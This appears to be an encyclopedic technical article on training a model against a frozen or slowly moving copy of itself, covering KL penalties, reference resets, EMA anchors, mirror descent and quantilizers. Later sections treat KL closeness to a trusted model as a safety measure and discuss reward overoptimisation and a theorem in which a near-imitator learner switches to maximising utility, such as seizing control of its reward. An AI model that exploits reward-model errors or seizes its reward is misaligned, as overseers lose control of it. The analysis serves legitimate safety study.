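# Training a model against a slower or frozen copy of itself

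## What it means to anchor a learner to an earlier copy of itself

Anchoring is a family of machine-learning techniques that hold a model near an earlier version of itself, or train it to predict that earlier version's outputs. A neural network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in many thousands of small steps. Most methods use only the newest weights, but an anchored method also keeps an older copy, which stays fixed or changes more slowly and influences each new step. Engineers train game-playing programs, image classifiers and chatbots this way, and at least one proposal for making very capable AI systems safe depends on it.

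An *anchor* is an earlier or averaged copy of a model that training pulls the model towards or takes targets from. The *learner* is the model whose weights are changing. The anchor is called a *target network* in reinforcement learning, a *teacher* in image recognition, and a *reference policy* in language model training. Zhang and Ba (2026) also call the reference policy an anchor in *EMA Policy Gradient*, and the term fits the other copies too.

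A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible output in a given situation, such as each legal move in a game or each possible reply to a prompt. A language model is a policy over text. It gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a high *reward*, a number that scores each output. A game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to imitate human judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four outputs from a language model and trained the reward model to predict the pick.

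### Penalty or target

An anchor can provide a *penalty* when a learner is trained on another objective, such as reward. The penalty is subtracted from the reward and grows as the learner's outputs move away from the anchor's. An anchor can instead supply the *targets* that the learner is trained to predict, much like labels in ordinary supervised learning.

An earlier copy of a learner can serve as an anchor, with a penalty for moving away from it, or as a source of training targets. Without the penalty, the learner still has a reward to pursue. If the newest weights produce the targets, the learner has to predict its own current output, which shifts every time it learns. A permanently frozen copy works as an anchor and is usually used for one. A permanently frozen source of targets would limit what the learner could discover, because the learner would keep predicting the outputs of a network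 that had stopped improving. Methods that take targets from a copy therefore update the copy as the learner changes, and they add something the copy lacked, such as game scores, a few labelled images, or a person's help in assembling answers.

The boundary between an anchor and a target is not perfectly sharp. Removing the reward from a penalised objective leaves only the pull towards the copy, which makes the copy the target.

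### KL divergence and the penalised objective

For policies, the usual measure of how far the learner is from the anchor is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a prompt $x$, a learner $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

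where the sum runs over every possible reply $y$. In words: see how many times likelier each reply is under the learner than under the reference, take the logarithm, and average over the replies the learner would give. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree on everything, and it has no upper limit.

For a prompt with only two possible answers, the reference might give each a probability of 0.5, while the learner, after some training, might give them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats.

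KL is not a true metric, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, although practitioners often call it a distance. Swapping the two policies in the example changes the result to 0.51 nats. The KL values of successive steps also don't add up to the KL between the endpoints. A learner that goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and then from 0.7 to 0.9 covers 0.08 nats and then 0.12, a total of 0.20, but it finishes 0.37 nats from where it began.

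The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also affects which changes are penalized most. With the learner first, the penalty is larger for picking up new habits than for dropping old ones. If the reference gave each of two answers half the time and the learner stops giving one of them, the penalty is 0.69 nats. If the reference gave an answer one time in a thousand and the learner gives it half the time, the penalty is about 2.8 nats.

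The *KL-penalised objective* puts reward and divergence together:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each nat of distance from the reference. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting this penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Reward overoptimisation* occurs when measured reward goes up while the quality it should measure goes down.

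Suppose the first answer in the example earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing. A learner that stays at the reference averages 0.5 and pays no charge. At 0.9 and 0.1 it averages 0.9 and pays 0.37β. The move is worth making as long as β is below about 1.09, and above that price only a smaller shift pays. (The exact optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.)

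There are too many possible replies to sum over, so trainers sample one from the learner, compute its log-probability under both models, and subtract the anchor's from the learner's. An estimate from a single sample can be far off. In the example, it is 0.59 nats for the first answer and −1.61 for the second, and it averages 0.37 over many samples from the learner. The method also requires running the anchor on every sampled reply.

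The penalty weight β need not stay fixed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they chose a target divergence in advance and used a controller to keep the learner near it, adjusting β by at most 2% at a time. Lambert reports that practitioners have since returned to a small constant β or dropped the penalty.

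### How old the copy is

Three rules govern how an anchor's weights, $\theta_{\text{a}}$, follow the learner's weights, $\theta$.

| Rule | The anchor's weights | Average age of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen anchor | $\theta_{\text{a}} = \theta_0$, the starting weights, throughout | Grows with training: $t$ steps at step $t$ |
| Periodic refresh | $\theta_{\text{a}} \leftarrow \theta$ every $M$ steps, with no change in between | About $M/2$ steps |
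| EMA anchor | $\theta_{\text{a}} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{a}} + \tau\,\theta$ at every step | About $1/\tau$ steps |

Under periodic refresh, the copy's age rises from zero to $M$ and then returns to zero, so its average age is $M/2$. When the anchor is a reference policy, the refresh is called a *reference reset*.

At each step, an exponential moving average (EMA) anchor moves a fraction $\tau$, called the *update rate*, of the way toward the learner's current weights. A rate of 0 keeps the anchor frozen, and a rate of 1 gives no lag. Once the learner has taken its next step, its weights from $k$ steps back make up a share $\tau(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ of the anchor, so the weights averaged into the anchor are on average $1/\tau$ steps old.

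An anchor refreshed every 2,000 steps and an EMA anchor with an update rate of 0.001 have the same average age, 1,000 steps, but they behave differently. The refreshed anchor is a real past version of the learner, never more than 2,000 steps old, and it changes in jumps. The EMA anchor is a weighted average of past versions and may not match any of them. It changes smoothly, and about 14% of the average comes from versions more than 2,000 steps old. Neither anchor stays tied to the original model. At an update rate of 0.001, the starting weights make up 37% of the EMA anchor after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000, by which point the anchor has mostly followed the learner's changes. *Drift* is the accumulated change away from the original model, in either a learner or a moving anchor.

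An anchor's age in steps also doesn't determine how far it is from the learner. Zhang and Ba define the *lag* as the learner's weights minus the anchor's, and this is small even for a very old anchor if the learner has nearly stopped changing. A large EMA update rate also leaves almost no lag. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tried EMA update rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and refreshes every 32 to 1,024 steps on a language model's reference policy, so their anchors ranged in average age from little more than one step to about 500.

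The symbol α has opposite meanings in two of the original papers. Gorbatovski and colleagues use it for the update rate, so α = 0 freezes the anchor. In the paper that introduced moving-average teachers, α is the fraction of the old anchor that each step keeps, so α = 0 means the anchor copies the learner with no lag.

### Where anchors appear

Target networks come from programs that learn to play video games. A value network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It trains partly on its own estimate for the next moment of play, so each update can also shift the target it is training toward. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues computed these targets with a copy of the network that they replaced at fixed intervals (*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*). Later that year, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues instead used a copy that moves slightly toward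 the current network at every step (*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*). *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2025) still describes periodic replacement as the conventional form.

Tarvainen and Valpola introduced moving-average teachers to image recognition in *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017). Only a small part of their images had labels, so on the rest they trained the learner to match the predictions of an EMA anchor that was given the same picture with different random distortions. They used an update rate of 0.01 at first and 0.001 later, which makes the average age of the weights in the teacher's average about 100 steps and then 1,000. They reasoned that the learner improves fast early on, so the teacher should discard its old weights quickly at that stage.

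*Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Jaques and colleagues, used a KL penalty to keep a new policy close to a sequence model already trained on data while the policy learned to earn reward. Its mathematics comes from a branch of control theory that the paper traces to 2007. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, with a reward learned from human choices. The reference policy in such work is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

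Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification*, first posted on 2 October 2016, gives a small example. A model cannot determine whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but it can give the amount of each that a litre will hold, and a person can use both figures to answer the original question. The model then trains to give such answers directly, and the person consults the improved model on something harder. The first experiments, reported in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), used a copy of the model with weights averaged over 1,000 batches of training data instead of the newest weights. The paper compares this copy to a target network.

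### What an anchor might buy

People give several reasons for using anchors, sometimes together. Ziegler and colleagues use a single KL term to keep the learner's outputs varied, to keep the learner in the region where the reward model is valid, and, in their style experiments, to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the human judges had not been asked to check. Zhang and Ba say the same term stabilizes training, reduces exploitation of the reward, and preserves what the base model could do.

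Anchoring a learner to an earlier copy of itself can have three distinct benefits. The first is steady optimisation, where training makes progress without oscillating, diverging or ending in *collapse*, in which outputs become constant, degenerate or useless. The second is preserved abilities, so that a model that could write code before training on mathematics can still do so afterwards. The third is preserved values or safe behaviour, so that a model that was honest, or that refused to help with a bioweapon, stays that way.

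Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. The networks in the video-game programs start from random weights, so the early copy has no skills or goals to preserve, yet the target network can still be essential to training. A chatbot could likewise keep its algebra scores and lose its refusals, or the reverse. Reward overoptimisation doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. A penalty that limits it keeps the learner away from outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. That is a kind of good behaviour, but it is little evidence of how the learner acts on prompts outside its training.

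Another possibility to rule out is that the anchor only slows the learner down. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop would do that too, without a second copy. Lillicrap and colleagues accepted that their slowly tracking copies might delay learning, but judged the gain in stability to be far larger. Comparing models after equal numbers of steps cannot settle the separate question of whether a model that changes less per step also ends up better.

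The evidence comes from mathematics, controlled experiments, reports from large training runs, and argument. Mathematics can show exactly what a penalty or an update rule implies, but under assumptions that real training only roughly meets. Zhang and Ba's stability conditions, for instance, assume that the gradient hardly changes over many steps. Controlled experiments that change only the anchor are the best evidence of cause, though most use small models and short runs. Reports from large training runs show what developers kept or dropped when a lot of money was at stake, but they seldom isolate the anchor's effect because the developers usually changed many other things at the same time. For iterated amplification, the claim that values survive copying rests mainly on argument. The 2018 experiments used five toy problems with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, so they could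 show that such training can be stable, but not that it would preserve a person's values.

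## How far a learner can travel when its anchor moves

A KL penalty to a frozen anchor limits how far the learner can move from the original model. If the anchor moves, the penalty limits only how fast the learner leaves the original, so with enough training the learner can go as far as the reward favours. Both results follow from short calculations, but real training only partly meets their assumptions.

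### The optimum under a frozen anchor

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, and let it serve as the reference policy. For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(y) - \beta \ln \pi(y) + \beta \ln \pi_0(y) \,\big]$$

The optimum already given in words, with its rescaling constant $Z$ written out, is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

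Taking logarithms gives $r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_0(y) = \beta \ln \pi^*(y) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting the right-hand side into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity, and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it line by line.

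The optimum multiplies the original odds of one reply over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 1, these odds can grow by at most a factor of about 2.72. The optimum's divergence from the original is at most the range of the rewards divided by β, which in this case is 1 nat.

Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With β at 1, the penalty keeps the optimal model close to the original, so it gives the answer only 0.27% of the time. Giving the answer 96% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 1 but incur a penalty of about 6.4 nats.

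Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) state the conditions for the formula in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. The reward must be bounded, and the learner can't use any reply to which the original gives zero probability, because the divergence would then be infinite. The formula also assumes that the learner can represent $\pi^*$. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it may be unable to raise the probability of one answer without changing the probabilities of others. If the network misses the optimum, the identity above shows that the objective falls short by β times the KL divergence between the policy it reaches and $\pi^*$.

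### What a refresh does to the optimum

Once the learner has reached this optimum, the trainer can copy it into the anchor and start another round with the same reward and the same β. The new optimum multiplies the new anchor's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and that anchor already contains one such factor. After $k$ rounds with a refresh between them,

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}$$

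where the symbol ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to 1". Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same rule. Training for $k$ rounds ends at the same policy as training once against the original with β divided by $k$. As the rounds continue, the effective penalty shrinks towards zero and nearly all the probability goes to the replies with the highest reward.

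For the answer that the original gives once in 1,000, with β still at 1, the rounds go as follows.

| Rounds completed | Probability of the answer | KL from the previous anchor (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.03 | 6.4 |

The ten steps sum to about 0.48 nats, yet the learner finishes about 6.4 nats from the original. More rounds would add little to the sum. In each round, the KL from the old policy to the new one plus the KL from the new to the old equals the gain in average reward divided by β. The average reward in the example can't rise by more than 1, so the steps can't sum to more than 1 nat, however many there are. With more rounds, the distance from the original climbs towards 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000. A training log that records only the divergence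 from the current anchor would never show more than 0.12 nats in this run, so a trainer has to keep the original model and measure against it to see the drift.

#### When rounds stop early

The algebra assumes that each round converges. How long that takes depends on β, and Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, give an equation for two competing answers. If $x$ is the logarithm of the odds between them and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

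$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta\,\big[\,\Delta r - \beta\,(x - x_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

The learner approaches its optimum at the rate $\eta\beta$, so after time $t$ it has covered a fraction $1 - e^{-\eta\beta t}$ of the distance. A round that stops early adds less than the full $\Delta r/\beta$ to the log-odds, but every round adds something, so the learner can still travel without limit. Refreshing the anchor doesn't save training either, because convergence is ten times slower when $\beta$ is ten times smaller. One long round at $\beta = 0.1$ needs as much training as ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ to get equally close to their shared endpoint.

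The equation treats common and rare answers alike. But ordinary policy-gradient training learns from sampled replies, which multiplies the right-hand side by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of the answer. At the start of the example, that factor is 0.001. The samples may not even include the answer. Many current methods sample a group of replies to the same prompt and compare their rewards. Xu and colleagues point out that a group gives no signal if every reply earns the same reward. With eight replies per group, this would be true of 99.2% of groups in the first round.

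Shu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for training on a stored set of replies. If the original model gives an answer with probability $p$, the trainer needs on the order of $1/p$ samples to make that answer highly probable, and more passes over a set that lacks the answer can't add it. A refresh helps because once the answer has become a little more common, the next batch of samples will contain more of it.

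#### When the reward changes

The exponent is $k\,r/\beta$ only if every round also uses the same reward. If the reward changes, the exponent becomes the sum of all the rewards used so far, divided by β. Errors add up in the same way. A reward model that overrates a reply by 0.1 raises that reply's odds by about 11% in one round at β = 1. If ten rounds repeat the error, the odds grow by a factor of 2.7. Retraining the reward model between rounds helps if its new errors differ from its old ones, because they then partly cancel in the sum.

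Training runs can follow different paths even when the algebra gives them the same endpoint. Ackermann and colleagues found that runs with reference resets reached a higher true reward than runs with a fixed reference and a correspondingly lower β, a difference that the algebra can't explain.

### The speed of a learner behind a moving average

An EMA anchor moves at every step, so there are no separate rounds to solve. Zhang and Ba instead approximate the dynamics near the learner's current weights. When the lag $\delta = \theta - \theta_{\text{a}}$ is small, the KL divergence between learner and anchor is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, where the *Fisher information matrix* $F$ measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the output probabilities. Along each eigenvector of $F$, this sensitivity is a single number $\lambda$, the curvature, which is high where small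 weight changes alter the outputs sharply and near zero where they have little effect.

Let $g$ be the slope of the reward in one such direction, and define $s = \eta\beta\lambda$, the product of learning rate, penalty weight and curvature. With update rate $\tau$, one training step gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta g - s\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = (1 - \tau - s)\,\delta_t + \eta g$$

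The reward pushes the learner forward by $\eta g$. The penalty pulls it back by a fraction $s$ of the lag, and the anchor closes a further fraction $\tau$ by following. (Zhang and Ba write $\eta$ for the share of the old anchor that each update keeps, which is $1 - \tau$ here.)

The lag settles to a steady value if $1 - \tau - s$ lies between −1 and 1, so $s$ must be below $2 - \tau$ even in the direction of highest curvature. This is Zhang and Ba's stability condition. With an update rate of 0.01, the lag settles smoothly for $s$ up to 0.99, oscillates before settling for $s$ between 0.99 and 1.99, and grows without limit beyond that. The instability comes from the penalty, which corrects the learner by more than the whole lag. A faster anchor narrows the stable range, lowering the upper limit on $s$ from 2 for a frozen anchor towards 1 for an anchor with almost no lag.

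A stable lag doesn't mean a stationary learner. Setting $\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t$ gives the steady lag, and putting that back into the learner's own update gives its speed:

$$\delta_* = \frac{\eta g}{\tau + s}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \eta g - s\,\delta_* = \frac{\tau}{\tau + s}\;\eta g$$

Without an anchor, the learner would move $\eta g$ per step. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $s = 0.09$, it moves at one tenth of that speed and keeps moving as long as the reward slopes upwards. With a frozen anchor ($\tau = 0$), the learner slows to a stop where the penalty's gradient cancels the reward's.

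The same equations describe an anchor that is refreshed periodically. The anchor is frozen between refreshes, so over a cycle of $M$ steps the learner averages $\big(1 - (1-s)^M\big)/(sM)$ of its unanchored speed. The table compares the anchors at $s = 0.09$, with distance from the start in units of one unanchored step. Refreshing every 200 steps gives the anchor an average age of about 100 steps, about the same as the EMA anchor's.

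| Steps taken | No anchor | EMA anchor, $\tau = 0.01$ | Refresh every 200 steps | Frozen anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 19 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 109 | 55.6 | 11.1 |

After 20 steps the three anchored learners have moved almost the same distance, so a short experiment could easily miss the difference between them. After 1,000 steps the learner with the EMA anchor has moved about ten times as far as the one with the frozen anchor. The learner with the refreshed anchor moves more slowly than the one with the EMA anchor, even though the two anchors have the same average age, because it nearly stops within 50 steps of each refresh and barely moves until the next one. The KL to the EMA anchor has been flat since roughly step 50, so the usual reading doesn't show the drift, as with reference resets.

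#### Is this only a lower learning rate?

Along a single direction, the penalty has nearly the same effect as a lower learning rate. Suppose an unlucky batch of samples moves the learner at random. Over the next few dozen steps, the penalty reverses nine tenths of that movement. With a learning rate ten times lower, the learner would have moved only a tenth as far in the first place. In the long run, the penalty shrinks the effects of noise and useful gradient by the same proportion, so in this model the anchor doesn't improve the ratio between them.

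The anchor slows the learner more in some directions than in others, which a single lower learning rate for all the weights can't do. Where the curvature is a tenth as high, $s$ is 0.009 and the learner keeps 53% of its speed instead of 10%. The slowdown is greatest for the changes that most affect the outputs.

#### Where the linear model fails

The derivation treats the slope and the curvature as constants, but both change during training. In the example of the rare answer, if the log-odds are the only adjustable weight, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. It rises from 0.001 at the start to 0.25 when the answer reaches 50%, then falls to 0.04 at 96%. The anchor therefore hardly slows the learner at first, slows it most in the middle and slows it less again near the end. The slope also shrinks as the reward approaches its maximum. The learner then slows down,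 the anchor catches up and the penalty vanishes, so the learner ends up where the reward alone would have taken it.

The quadratic approximation also requires a small lag, so it may fail when the anchor's update rate is very low and the anchor falls too far behind. The equations describe plain gradient steps, but Zhang and Ba trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, and moved the anchor only once every ten iterations. The speed of a real run therefore can't be calculated directly from its settings. The qualitative result still carries over, in that a moving-average anchor limits how fast the learner can move but sets no fixed boundary on how far it can travel.

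### An anchor that moves only part of the way

A trainer can also build the anchor from both the original and the current policy. A *geometric mixture* with weight $a$ on the current policy is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{1-a}\; \pi_\theta(y)^{a}$$

which amounts to averaging log-probabilities and rescaling. Xu and colleagues prove that this is the best compromise in a specific sense: it minimises a weighted sum of the KL divergence from the mixture to the original and from the mixture to the learner. A weight of 0 gives the frozen anchor, and a weight of 1 makes the learner its own reference.

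Suppose the trainer rebuilds the mixture after each converged round. The new log-odds between two answers are then $(1-a)$ times the original log-odds, plus $a$ times the current ones, plus $\Delta r/\beta$. They stop changing when the learner reaches

$$\pi_\infty(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/((1-a)\beta)}$$

This is the frozen-anchor optimum with β multiplied by $1-a$. The anchor's pull is weaker, but it still limits how far the learner can move for any $a$ below 1. With $a = 0.9$ and β = 1, the rare answer reaches 40% after ten rounds and settles at 96%. With a fully refreshed anchor, it passes 96% in the tenth round and continues toward 100%.

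If the trainer instead rebuilds the mixture at every gradient step and treats it as fixed while computing the gradient, training follows the same path as it would with a frozen anchor and a lower β. The log-probability gap between the learner and the mixture is always $1-a$ times the learner's gap from the original, plus a constant for each prompt. The gradient is therefore exactly that of a frozen anchor with a penalty weight of $(1-a)\beta$.

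*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses such a mixture for a harder problem. It replaces the reward with the probability that a person prefers one reply to another, so a policy's score depends on its opponent. The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, which here means a policy that no other policy beats when both are penalized for their distance from the original. At each step, the learner improves against the mixture, with a penalty for its KL divergence from the mixture. The original's weight in the mixture is the step size times a penalty weight $c$. With a fixed reward $r$ instead of a preference, the step size would cancel and the learner would converge to $\pi_0\,e^{r/c}$, rescaled, so the small steps would lead to the same policy as a frozen anchor.

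For the preference problem, the paper proves that with suitably shrinking steps, the divergence from the equilibrium to the learner is at most $8/(c^2(T+1))$ after $T$ steps. At $c = 0.1$, this bound falls to 0.1 nats after about 8,000 steps. The proof covers a table in which every reply's probability can change independently, not a neural network. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same kind of mixture to whole conversations. The method also needs replies drawn from the mixture, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that exact sampling from it is hard in practice. Computing the mixture's rescaling constant requires a sum over every possible reply.

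### Mirror descent and trust regions

Optimisation theory has long used anchors that move at every step, though for a different purpose. In *mirror descent*, each step maximises a local estimate of the objective minus a penalty for distance from the current point, which keeps the step within the region where the estimate is accurate. When KL divergence is the distance, a round of training to convergence followed by a reference reset is one step of mirror descent with step size $1/\beta$. Shu and colleagues make this connection and add that each round stopped before convergence contributes an extra error. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) shows that when $\beta$ is large, the penalised optimum is one step of *natural gradient* ascent from the reference, with learning rate $1/\beta$. Natural gradient ascent is steepest ascent with step length measured by KL.

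A *trust region* caps the divergence of each update instead of penalizing it. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) finds that replacing the cap with a penalty changes only the learning rate, and *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) lists trust-region and natural-gradient methods among those that mirror descent can recover. Capping each update doesn't limit the total change over many updates. If each round in the rare-answer example can move up to 0.12 nats, the answer's probability can rise from 0.1% to about 4%, 17%, 38%, 62%, 84% and 99% in six rounds.

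Gorbatovski and colleagues named their moving-reference methods after trust regions because of this resemblance. They acknowledge that updating the reference relaxes the constraint on distance from the starting model, but argue that moving away from it is not harmful in itself if quality improves.

The guarantees for mirror descent concern total reward and do not limit how far the policy can move from where it started. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* cites two analyses in which the method earns nearly as much total reward as the best fixed policy, even if the reward changes arbitrarily between rounds, provided that the learner knows how its actions change its surroundings.

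A learner can have a moving anchor and a fixed one at the same time. *Magnetic mirror descent*, developed for two-player games, has one KL penalty to the previous policy and another to a fixed policy called the magnet. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the magnet prevents the oscillation that ordinary policy gradients can show in games. The two penalties add up to a single penalty towards a geometric mixture of the magnet and the previous policy. Once the learner settles, its previous and current policies are the same, so the penalty between them is zero. For a fixed reward, the final policy therefore depends on the magnet and its weight, and the moving anchor affects only how quickly the learner reaches it.

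*NashDreamer* (2026) explains that a fixed magnet leads the players to a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which they favour better moves without always choosing the best, so a perfect opponent can always gain something against them. Letting the magnet move could remove that weakness, and *Configurable Mirror Descent* (2024) does move it towards the learner at a separate rate. But *NashDreamer* reports that there is no known proof that magnetic mirror descent still converges when the magnet changes or its weight fades.

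## What closeness to a trusted model does and does not guarantee

If people trust the original model, keeping the learner close to a frozen copy of it can serve as a safety measure. This works even when nobody knows what is wrong with the reward or can list the outcomes to avoid, because it limits every departure from the original.

### How rare a rare outcome stays

A finite KL divergence rules out anything that the original never produces, and it also caps outcomes that are merely rare. Let $p$ be the probability that the original produces one of a set of harmful replies, and $q$ the probability that the learner does. Sorting all replies into two groups, harmful and harmless, can't increase the divergence, so a learner within $D$ nats of the original satisfies

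$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le D, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad q \le \frac{D+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

The table gives the highest $q$ that the first inequality allows.

| KL from the original (nats) | Original: 1 in 100 | Original: 1 in a million | Original: 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 36% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
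| 10 | 100% | 76% | 39% |

At a divergence of 0.001 nats from the original model, an outcome that had a one-in-a-million chance stays rarer than one in 4,000. At 0.1 nats, its probability can reach 1.2%, which is 12,000 times the original probability $p$. Making the outcome a million times rarer in the original lowers the cap at 0.1 nats only from 1.2% to 0.5%, because the bound depends on $p$ only through its logarithm.

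These caps describe a learner that puts all its divergence into the harmful outcome. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective is less extreme if the reward is bounded. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, it can multiply a reply's odds by at most 2.72, so a one-in-a-million reply stays below three in a million. At β = 0.1, the maximum factor is about 22,000.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed capping that factor directly. A *quantilizer* takes a trusted distribution over actions, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth, so it makes those actions ten times as likely as before and never takes the others. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), Taylor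 also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

The KL divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer from its trusted distribution is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A KL limit of 2.3 nats alone would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to rise to 20%, but the quantilizer keeps that probability at or below 0.001%.

However, the factor applies to each choice, so an agent that quantilizes six choices in a row can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. The cap on harm also assumes that the side effects missing from the utility function are never beneficial. If the trusted distribution does little harm on average because large benefits offset large harms, the top tenth could contain the harms without the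 benefits.

### When the original only imitates people

Before reinforcement learning, a language model predicts human text. The people who wrote that text may be trustworthy in some respect (for example, they never try to seize control of their own pay), but the model used as the anchor only approximates them. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examined what closeness to an imitator implies about closeness to the people it imitates.

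Suppose a human demonstrator never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from demonstrator to imitator can be only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes does what the demonstrator never does. KL divergence doesn't obey the *triangle inequality*, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance through a third. Training an imitator minimises the divergence from demonstrator to imitator, which barely penalises small probabilities on things people never do. Later training on a reward can amplify those probabilities.

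#### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues go on to study an ideal imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrator's actions. A program of $L$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-L}$, so simple programs count for more, and the weights then shift towards programs that predict the data well. The learner maximises a utility $U$ between 0 and 1, and the danger is that near-maximal utility requires something terrible, such as taking control of the reward. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. Theorem 1 states that when $E$ happens, for any value $v$ below the best attainable, there is a policy that achieves more than $v$ with

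$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) < \frac{\Delta}{\ln 2}, \qquad \Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi)$$

Here the $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, $\xi$ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and $d$ is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The divergence is the total over the policy's remaining life.

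For the proof, take any program that might describe the demonstrator. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then starts maximising utility. The extra code takes $\Delta$ bits, so the new program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the old one. Data from before $E$ can't distinguish the two programs, so the imitator must assign some probability to the demonstrator becoming a utility maximiser after $E$. A learner can therefore start maximising utility when $E$ happens. The switch adds to its divergence from the imitator, but the later behaviour adds little, because the imitator soon predicts it.

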